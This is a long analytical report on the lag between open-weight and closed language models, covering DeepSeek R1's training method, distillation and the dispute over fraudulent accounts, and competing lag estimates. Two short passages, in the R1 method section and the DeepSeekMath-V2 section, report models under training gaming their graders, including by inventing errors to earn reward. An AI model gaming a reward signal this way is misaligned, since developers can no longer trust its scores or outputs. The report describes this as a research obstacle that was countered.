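QwQ, an open-weight model, passed o1-preview on the AIME mathematics exam after 76 days. It was still 19 points behind on science, so it had matched o1-preview only in mathematics. R1 was level with the December version of o1 in mathematics 34 days after that version's date. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, R1 scored below even o1-preview, though R1-Zero matched o1.

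DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is hard to access from mainland China. The AIME 2024 questions had also been public for about a year, so a model might have seen them in training. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested R1 on the 2025 exam, whose questions were published after R1 was trained. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 and o1 averaged 12.0, which suggests R1 was slightly behind.

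Raschka also puts R1's lag at 130 days, using a broad index of skills. OpenAI had released o1-preview 130 days before R1 came out, so on that index R1 had caught up with o1-preview but not necessarily with the full o1. By the same measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release, so R1 did not catch up unusually fast. OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1's release.

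### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1-Zero shows the method most clearly, because DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Guo and colleagues started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had been through only its initial training on text. They then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks every answer. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final result with the known solution. For a programming problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does the required layout.
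3. The program compares each answer's reward with the average for the group.
4. The training process adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The relative score in the third step is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.

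Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer scores about −0.58. If two answers are correct, the correct ones score 1 and the wrong ones −1. A rare success has more influence on the model than a common one. If all four are correct, or all four are wrong, no answer differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

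DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an answer will receive. DeepSeek used the group average instead, which saved the memory and computing needed for a second network. DeepSeek also limited how far a single update could change the model, and penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

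R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers, the score was 86.7%. Its answers grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Part of the improvement came suddenly at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer.

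R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1 more useful, DeepSeek began its training with a few thousand readable examples, made by cleaning up R1-Zero's correct answers. It then ran the reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it trained the model on about 800,000 examples of reasoning, writing and other tasks, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but improved much more at following instructions and at general writing.

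### Why rivals found the method so soon

The training method was simple, and DeepSeek had published the main part of it seven months before OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the group comparison in February 2024 and used it to raise a small model's score on competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. A participant in the forum discussion noted that several other papers on this kind of training had come out over the previous year.

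More complicated ideas did not work as well for DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues tried having a model grade each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or tell whether it was right, and a model under training learns to exploit such a grader. They also tried a search method from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, but it struggled because a text can continue in far more ways than a board game. R1 matches o1, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its method to show whether the two models work the same way.

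The recipe needs a strong model to start from. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed on AIME because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. DeepSeek succeeded with models of 32 billion parameters and more. The formula helps to explain why. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers has about a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer. If it solves the question 0.1% of the time, the chance is under 2%, so nearly every group is useless for training.

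*Beware of the new scaling paradigm* quotes Vladimir Nesov, who pointed out soon after o1 came out that OpenAI had shown what post-training could do for a GPT-4-level model. Companies that had already caught up with GPT-4 could now add reasoning without repeating that work.

OpenAI's announcement also gave rivals evidence that the effort would be worthwhile. It included graphs of o1's accuracy rising with more computing power, and a few complete examples of its reasoning. The commenter who expected replication within 6 to 12 months thought catching up was always much easier once someone had proved that an idea worked and given hints about how. Cottier had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-3. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, but this did little to offset the help that the announcement gave rivals.

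DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's models more directly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in their base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say they added none on purpose. To test whether their method works without such help, they applied it to a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. The method therefore works without o1's reasoning to copy. But 22.3% is far below R1's score, so the experiment doesn't show how well R1 would have done without OpenAI's answers in the training data.

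Other developers could build on R1 in turn. On March 5, 2025, 44 days after R1's release, Alibaba published QwQ-32B and described it as comparable to R1, though it had only 32 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion. Alibaba explained that reinforcement learning is effective on strong base models (quoted in Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). It had already released its first reasoning model in November 2024, so R1's paper probably accounts for only part of that speed. Developers also trained small models on R1's answers, which was even cheaper.

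### What R1 cost

Guo and colleagues put the cost of turning DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Of this, $202,000 was for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for creating training examples. They ran 512 of NVIDIA's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero.

This doesn't include the base model, V3. According to the forum discussion, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, which brings the total to $5.9 million. Reasoning made up only 5% of that, so a company that already had a similar base model could have added the ability for a few hundred thousand dollars, while one starting from nothing would have needed about 20 times as much.

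The whole project must have cost more than $5.9 million, because that figure leaves out salaries, early experiments and failed attempts. DeepSeek would have spent about $24 million on computing if its total was about four times the cost of the final runs, the ratio Cottier estimated for GPT-3. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, almost 100 times the number it used for R1-Zero. If that is right, R1 is not evidence that a small company could have done the same.

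Epoch AI described R1 as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI has not disclosed what it spent on training o1, so this figure is best read as comparing what the two companies charged users. It doesn't show how much less it cost to match o1 than to develop it first.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, requires contestants to prove their answers to six problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their closed models had reached gold-medal scores on that year's problems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), first posted the same month, reports the same result using software that makes an existing model check and improve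 its own proofs.

An open-weight model followed in November, about four months later. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that DeepSeek's model solved five of the six problems, for 83.3% of the points. They first trained a model to grade proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader learned to predict these marks and list the errors. The grader could earn a full reward by predicting the right mark and inventing the errors, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the errors were real. They then used the grader's marks to reward a model that writes proofs, and also rewarded that model for judging its own work honestly. In the last two rounds of training, automatic graders replaced the mathematicians entirely.

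The model needed a lot of computing to reach its score. For each hard problem, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the best proofs and the criticisms of them to write up to 512 new versions, and repeated this for as many as 16 rounds. Anyone can download the weights, but few people could afford to run them this way.

The comparison with the closed models is also imperfect, because DeepSeek's own experts graded the proofs, and by November the problems and their solutions had been online for four months. Shao and colleagues report that on a separate set of 60 proof problems from DeepMind, their model beat DeepMind's gold-medal model on the easier half and came close on the harder half. Proofs are much harder to check than numerical answers, yet the lag was about as long as R1's. This is some evidence against Lambert's view that hard-to-check work will hold open-weight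 models back. DeepSeek trained a model to check the proofs, which may be harder to do in fields where experts disagree about what counts as a correct answer.

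## Learning from a rival's outputs, 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek let everyone read R1's reasoning, so other developers could train their models on it. Training one model (the student) on text produced by another (the teacher) is called distillation. It has become the most disputed explanation of how Chinese companies keep up with American ones, especially since February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting millions of Claude's answers through fake accounts.

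### How distillation works

A developer that wants to learn from a rival's model goes through four steps:

1. It collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, or has a model write them.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and records the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It removes duplicates and poor examples.
4. It trains the student to predict the recorded text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.

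The original method, from 2015, used more information than this. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Suppose a teacher has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. The student's error can be measured against the token that the teacher wrote, or against all of the teacher's probabilities:

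$$L_{\text{written}}=-\log q(y)\qquad\qquad L_{\text{full}}=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log q(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$, $q(v)$ is the student's, and $y$ is the token that the teacher wrote. Training reduces the error. With the first formula, an answer of "Canberra" only teaches the student to expect Canberra. With the second, the student also learns that Sydney is a much more likely answer than Tuesday. Written answers would teach the same thing on average, but Sydney would appear in only about one answer in 12, and the developer has to pay for every answer. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of closed models get only the text, without the information needed for the original method.

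An answer alone also leaves out how the teacher model found it. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prints a model's work on an AIME problem about a game in which two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The problem asks how many pile sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. A student model can't learn much from the answer, 809. It can learn more from the reasoning, which tries small piles first, notices that the second player wins at 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12, and counts the sizes that fit the pattern. Rivals therefore want the reasoning most, and OpenAI hid o1's. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably also why Google stopped showing the full reasoning of its Gemini models.

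### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The developers of Koala, the small free model that Sernau's memo cited, had trained it partly on ChatGPT's conversations. In May 2023 they and a colleague published a discouraging study of this method, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023).

They trained GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that were already online. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

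Tests of knowledge and skill, however, showed no improvement. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20% to 15% after the training. It did no better at programming or on the MMLU subject test, and training on more conversations did not help. The model had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the imitation 81%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters who did not know the subject could easily mistake a confident, well-organized answer for a correct one.

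Imitation worked much better when Gudibande and colleagues aimed it at one task. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 more questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained the 13-billion-parameter model on those instead. The model scored 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. They concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation. But they also argued that a company with a base model as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's behavior.

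### Passing on reasoning in 2025

By January 2025, open-weight base models were much stronger, and teacher models had begun to output their reasoning. DeepSeek used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples and trained six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them, without reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the version with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the AIME mathematics exam, above o1-preview's 44.6%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score, but it scored only 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. Those questions require more factual knowledge, which a very small model has less room to store.

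Muennighoff and colleagues set out to find how few examples were enough. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write its reasoning and answer for each. They removed the questions that two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models could already solve, then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B on these took 26 minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

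They also found a simple way to make the finished model, s1, think for longer. When it was about to stop, their software removed the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". The model often then checked its work and corrected a mistake.

DeepSeek had used Qwen2.5-32B too, so we can compare several ways of improving the same model:

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Teacher's examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
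|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's instruction-trained version | – | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | none | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| s1 with added "Wait" | 1,000 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek's distillation from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

DeepSeek trained a small model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, but it performed far worse than the one trained to copy R1. With a good teacher model available, copying worked better for a small model than reinforcement learning and took less computing power.

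The AIME results for s1 are less precise than they look, because the exam has only 30 questions. Without the added "Wait", s1's lead over o1-preview is fewer than two questions. On science, s1 trailed o1-preview by about 14 points even with the extra thinking time. The choice of training examples seems to have mattered more than their number. A model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7% on AIME. One trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, only one question more than s1, and its training took more than 50 times as much computing.

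Only 53.6% of the Gemini answers in s1's training set were correct. This fits Muennighoff and colleagues' explanation that Qwen learned to reason during its initial training and the examples only brought that ability out. If the examples had mainly taught Qwen facts, so many wrong answers would probably have hurt its performance more.

These results are compatible with those from 2023. Qwen2.5-32B was a much better starting point than LLaMA, and Gudibande and colleagues had separately varied the size of the base model and found that larger ones did better. Competition mathematics is also a fairly narrow target, and imitation had worked on a narrow target in 2023. Qwen's teachers supplied long reasoning as well as answers, but none of these studies isolated the effect of the reasoning, so we can't tell how much it contributed. The $14 leaves out nearly all of the real cost, since Alibaba had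 paid for the base model and Google for the teacher.

### The dispute over fake accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accuses three Chinese companies of getting access anyway through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says they used services that resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned.

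| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, use of tools, operating a computer, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of tools |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, which produces training material even when a model's real reasoning is hidden. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and it redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

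Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the claim. It also has an interest in the claim being believed, because it uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Eleven days before the announcement, MiniMax released M2.5, which came within a point of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic doesn't name the model that MiniMax was training, so it's unclear from its account whether M2.5 reached that score because of training on Claude's outputs.

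None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. By October Moonshot had denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

In February OpenAI told members of a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models (Defense One, 2026). In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from Chen and Zhang (2026). Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quotes a Chinese expert who saw the charge as an attempt to hold back China's progress.

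The American government took up the issue in April. On April 22 a House committee advanced a bill to create a public list of the companies responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day the White House accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised to work with American companies to identify it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation.

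China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations a day later. It called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had been more accommodating and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

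Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. Some Chinese researchers have openly described doing it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about distillation. In a 2024 study among them, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*).

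### How much of the catching up it explains

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American accusations do not show how much the extracted data improved anyone's model. The amount of text is a rough guide. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He helped build an open model, Olmo 3, with 20 billion tokens of comparable material, and thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. He therefore believes the Claude data could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models.

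He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but their volume alone is a weak reason to dismiss them. On his assumption they contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, close to the roughly 4 billion that DeepSeek used to train six smaller models on R1's reasoning. A better reason is that DeepSeek already had R1, so it had less to gain from examples of reasoning than a company without a reasoning model.

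Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far distillation can make up for a follower's lack of computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. If "several" means three to five, a follower with 10% of the leader's computing could do as well as a company with 30 to 50%.

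The evidence for this estimate is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of its training method. GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI distilled, is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 in only about 56% of comparisons. But the mini models do clearly worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may score better on popular benchmarks than their general ability justifies, so distillation could make a lag look shorter than it is.

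Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, gives a different explanation for its progress. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and within four months announced GLM-5.3, which scored above Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks. Lambert's *GLM-5.3*, published in Interconnects, quotes the company as saying, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." It kept the same base model and trained it on more environments and more varied tasks, using more computing power.

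Lambert takes this as evidence that distillation is not the main cause. In large-scale reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into the student model's own attempts at each task, which a rival's answers can't replace. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he adds that Fable 5 probably came out too late to be a teacher for GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field and needs a first set of examples, and that it matters less as reinforcement learning grows. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise describes distillation as a useful start for reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

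Z.ai's statement is weaker evidence than Lambert suggests. The unchanged base model rules out better initial training as the cause, but post-training can include distillation as well as reinforcement learning. Anthropic says companies that extract data from Claude also use it to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, so Z.ai could have used a rival's model to build "more environments". No published evidence shows that it did so for GLM-5.3, and Anthropic did not name the company in February.

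Part of Lambert's preferred explanation is that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equal one in May and releases it at once, the lag is one month between releases but four months between finished models. He also mentions that Chinese companies buy training environments from American suppliers, and that Z.ai focuses on fewer uses, leaving out image processing.

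The dispute would be easier to judge if the extraction stopped and the lags then grew. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%, but Chinese companies reportedly turned to OpenAI's models instead. Anonymous sources cited by IBTimes UK say Moonshot relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. No published records confirm this.

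A developer can prevent direct distillation by giving outsiders no access to the model. A rival without access to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could not record its answers. Rivals could still learn from the Claude models on general sale, and Anthropic said in its June letter that distillation was helping China reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. Rivals could also make progress without distillation, as David Baker's laboratory did when it came close to matching AlphaFold 2 before outsiders could run it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to distillation would be only a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies more than large ones with their own data.

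## The gap between closed and open-weight models, 2025 to 2026

Analysts disagree about how much distillation helps followers and how far behind those followers are. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 put open-weight models anywhere from about two to 18 months behind closed ones. Much of that spread comes from differences in method, so the estimates conflict less than they seem to.

### Four measurements

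In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been about three months behind on the ECI, on average, since January 2023. In May 2026 it estimated an average lag of four months for the first five months of that year. Raschka calculated in December 2026 that several leading open-weight models had been roughly two to six months behind when their weights were released, from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. In a fourth comparison, also from 2026 and based on 17 benchmarks, open-weight models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

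| Measurement | Scale | What counts as level | What it summarizes | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | no statistically significant difference | each level of capability since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% range 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | ahead in at least 5% of resamples | each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | an equal or higher score | release days of selected models | 2 to 6 months |
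| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | nine public tests | crossing the same score threshold | every threshold crossed | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | eight private tests | crossing the same score threshold | every threshold crossed | 8 to 10 months |

The rise in the estimated gap from three months to four does not show that the gap grew. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's range of error, and the two estimates cover different periods. The later one also averages over calendar days, which tends to make the estimated gap longer.

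Both of Epoch AI's estimates count a slightly lower score as a match. The first, for example, treats DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Raschka requires an equal or higher score, which makes his lags longer. But he measures them only on release days, when they are shortest, and only for prominent models.

The comparison of 17 benchmarks measures the time between a closed model crossing a threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart. A new open-weight model often crosses several thresholds at once, including some that closed models crossed long before. Similarly, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it passed three former ECI records at once, which were then 240, 217 and 161 days old. The first model to reach Kimi's own score, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come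 out 133 days earlier. A lag at release uses only the 133 days, whereas a method that counts every step gives a longer average from the same events.

The measured gap depends just as much on the choice of test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Raschka put the same model 95 days behind on the Progress Index. The lag on the ECI is more than four months, partly because Kimi K3 was weak at advanced mathematics. It scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

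The gap between open-weight and closed models is also easy to confuse with the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. That is about twice its first estimate for open-weight models, although most leading open-weight models are now Chinese. At least part of the difference comes from the early years, when Meta's Llama models kept the open-weight lag short. From July 2024 on, the comparison of 17 benchmarks gives nearly the same results for Chinese open-weight models as for all open-weight models.

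### Narrowing, widening or steady

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models are catching up to closed ones faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long an open-weight model took to match the first closed model of each. In the reasoning era this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 in May 2025. In the agent era it took 4.8 months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

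Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which models represent each era. On Raschka's index, the original R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days, or 4.3 months. If we use that figure for the second era, the time to match did not fall between the second era and the third. If we start the third era with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, its time to match rises from 4.8 months to six.

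The 17 benchmarks show the opposite trend. The gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes a steady gap of about six months, and Epoch AI's two estimates are compatible with this. The evidence is too noisy to rule out a slow change in either direction, but none of these series shows open-weight models about to overtake closed ones.

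### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 contain an apparent contradiction. Open-weight models were on average eight ECI points behind the best closed ones. According to Epoch AI's later analysis of the trend, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, eight points should take

$$\frac{8}{14}\times 12 \approx 6.9\text{ months}$$

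Yet the measured lag is four months. Most of the difference comes from the rule for near misses. The scores for May 28, the last day of the study, show this. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had 151.6 points, and the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.4. That gap of 7.8 points equals 6.6 months at the average rate.

We can also measure the gap directly from release dates. The first closed model to pass Kimi's score was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 points and was released on November 18, 2025, 191 days (6.3 months) before Kimi. A small difference between the two estimates remains because the frontier rises in steps, whenever a company releases a better model, rather than at a steady 14 points a year.

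Under Epoch AI's lenient rule, however, Kimi only has to come out ahead in one resample in 20 to count as level with another model. If it meets that standard against both Gemini 3 Pro and the next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2 points), the lag starts with GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026, and is only 112 days, or 3.7 months.

The strict rule raises the average for the whole period to six months. The remaining month is within the error of the estimate, since the average gap could have been from 7 to 11 points. The lenient rule is useful for deciding whether two models are distinguishable, but six months is the better figure for predicting when an open-weight model will reach a given score.

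### Public and private tests

The comparison of 17 benchmarks used the same method for public and private tests, so the method can't explain why the lag is almost twice as long on the private ones. One likely cause is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for well-known tests, or fail to remove test questions from training data. Epoch AI also considers heavier tuning a plausible reason open-weight models do worse on private tests. Lambert reports many complaints that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was tuned to benchmarks, though he adds that faults in Alibaba's own service may explain some of the model's odd behavior.

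Other causes may exaggerate the difference. Testers who want to keep their questions secret run Chinese models through another company instead of the developer's own service, and that company may have set the model up badly. Closed developers also have access to material from some private tests. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, which could have raised its scores and made open-weight models look further behind. The three reasoning benchmarks, where the gap was largest, were all private, so part of the difference may come from the subject they test rather than from their being private.

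Results on more unusual tasks also suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, and six to seven months behind on hacking tests. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag can mean a large difference in capability.

Developers also choose which results to publish. According to scaling01, Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent tasks. None tested work with very long texts, and the few that involved mathematics were not demanding. The scores support the claim that Kimi was close to the frontier in coding, but not that it was equally good overall.

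Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at six to 18 months, far more than most of the measurements. This is the judgment of an analyst who thinks public benchmarks miss many of the leaders' most impressive improvements, and it can't be checked the way a lag on a named test can. The private tests support the view that the gap is larger than public benchmarks show. They make eight to ten months a reasonable estimate for work that differs from the popular benchmarks, but they don't directly support 18.

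All these comparisons also leave out closed models that only their developers can use, so they may understate the gap. Cloutier and colleagues note that if Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable 5. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, scaling01 suspected that the American companies had already finished stronger models and were holding them back.

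### From data centers to home computers

Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed weights alone would fill the memory of at least 44 top gaming graphics cards. A second lag therefore matters for anyone who wants to run a model on their own computer at home.

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the frontier. It based the comparison on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500. About a quarter of the memory has to hold the text the model is working on and other running data. Most of the rest is available for the model's parameters, which take up about half a byte each after compression, so a model can have up to roughly 40 billion parameters.

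Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best models of that size and another to the frontier, and measured the average distance between them:

| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU subject test | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote between two answers | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% about seven months earlier.

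Frontier performance therefore reached home computers within about a year. The longer lag on LM Arena fits Epoch AI's warning that developers often optimize small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate assumes that a model handles only about 8,000 tokens at a time. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer. A model then needs more than twice as much memory for the data it stores as it runs, so only a smaller model fits on the same computer. For long tasks, the real delay is probably longer than the table shows.

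### Why larger budgets did not widen the gap

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Lambert writes that he and many other experts expected such resources to give closed models a growing lead over open-weight models.

Part of the answer is that a constant ratio between budgets produces a constant delay. Epoch AI guesses that the overall difference in computing has not changed much over time, and that this is why the difference in capability has not changed much either. Suppose a leader has $R$ times as much effective computing as a follower, and its effective computing grows by a factor of $g$ each year. The follower is then where the leader was

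$$12\times\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}\text{ months ago}$$

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year. If better methods also triple each year what a given amount of computing can achieve, as researchers have estimated, $g$ is about 12. A tenfold advantage then produces a lag of 11 months, and each further doubling of the advantage adds a little over three months.

Eleven months is longer than most measured lags, so followers must make up some of the difference. If distillation narrows a tenfold advantage by a factor of three to five, the remaining advantage is about two to three times, and the formula gives a lag of three to six months. This matches the measurements on public tests, but the match is weak evidence because the factor of three to five is a guess. The formula also assumes that only computing and general progress in methods matter, and it uses total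 spending as a stand-in for the computing that goes into a model.

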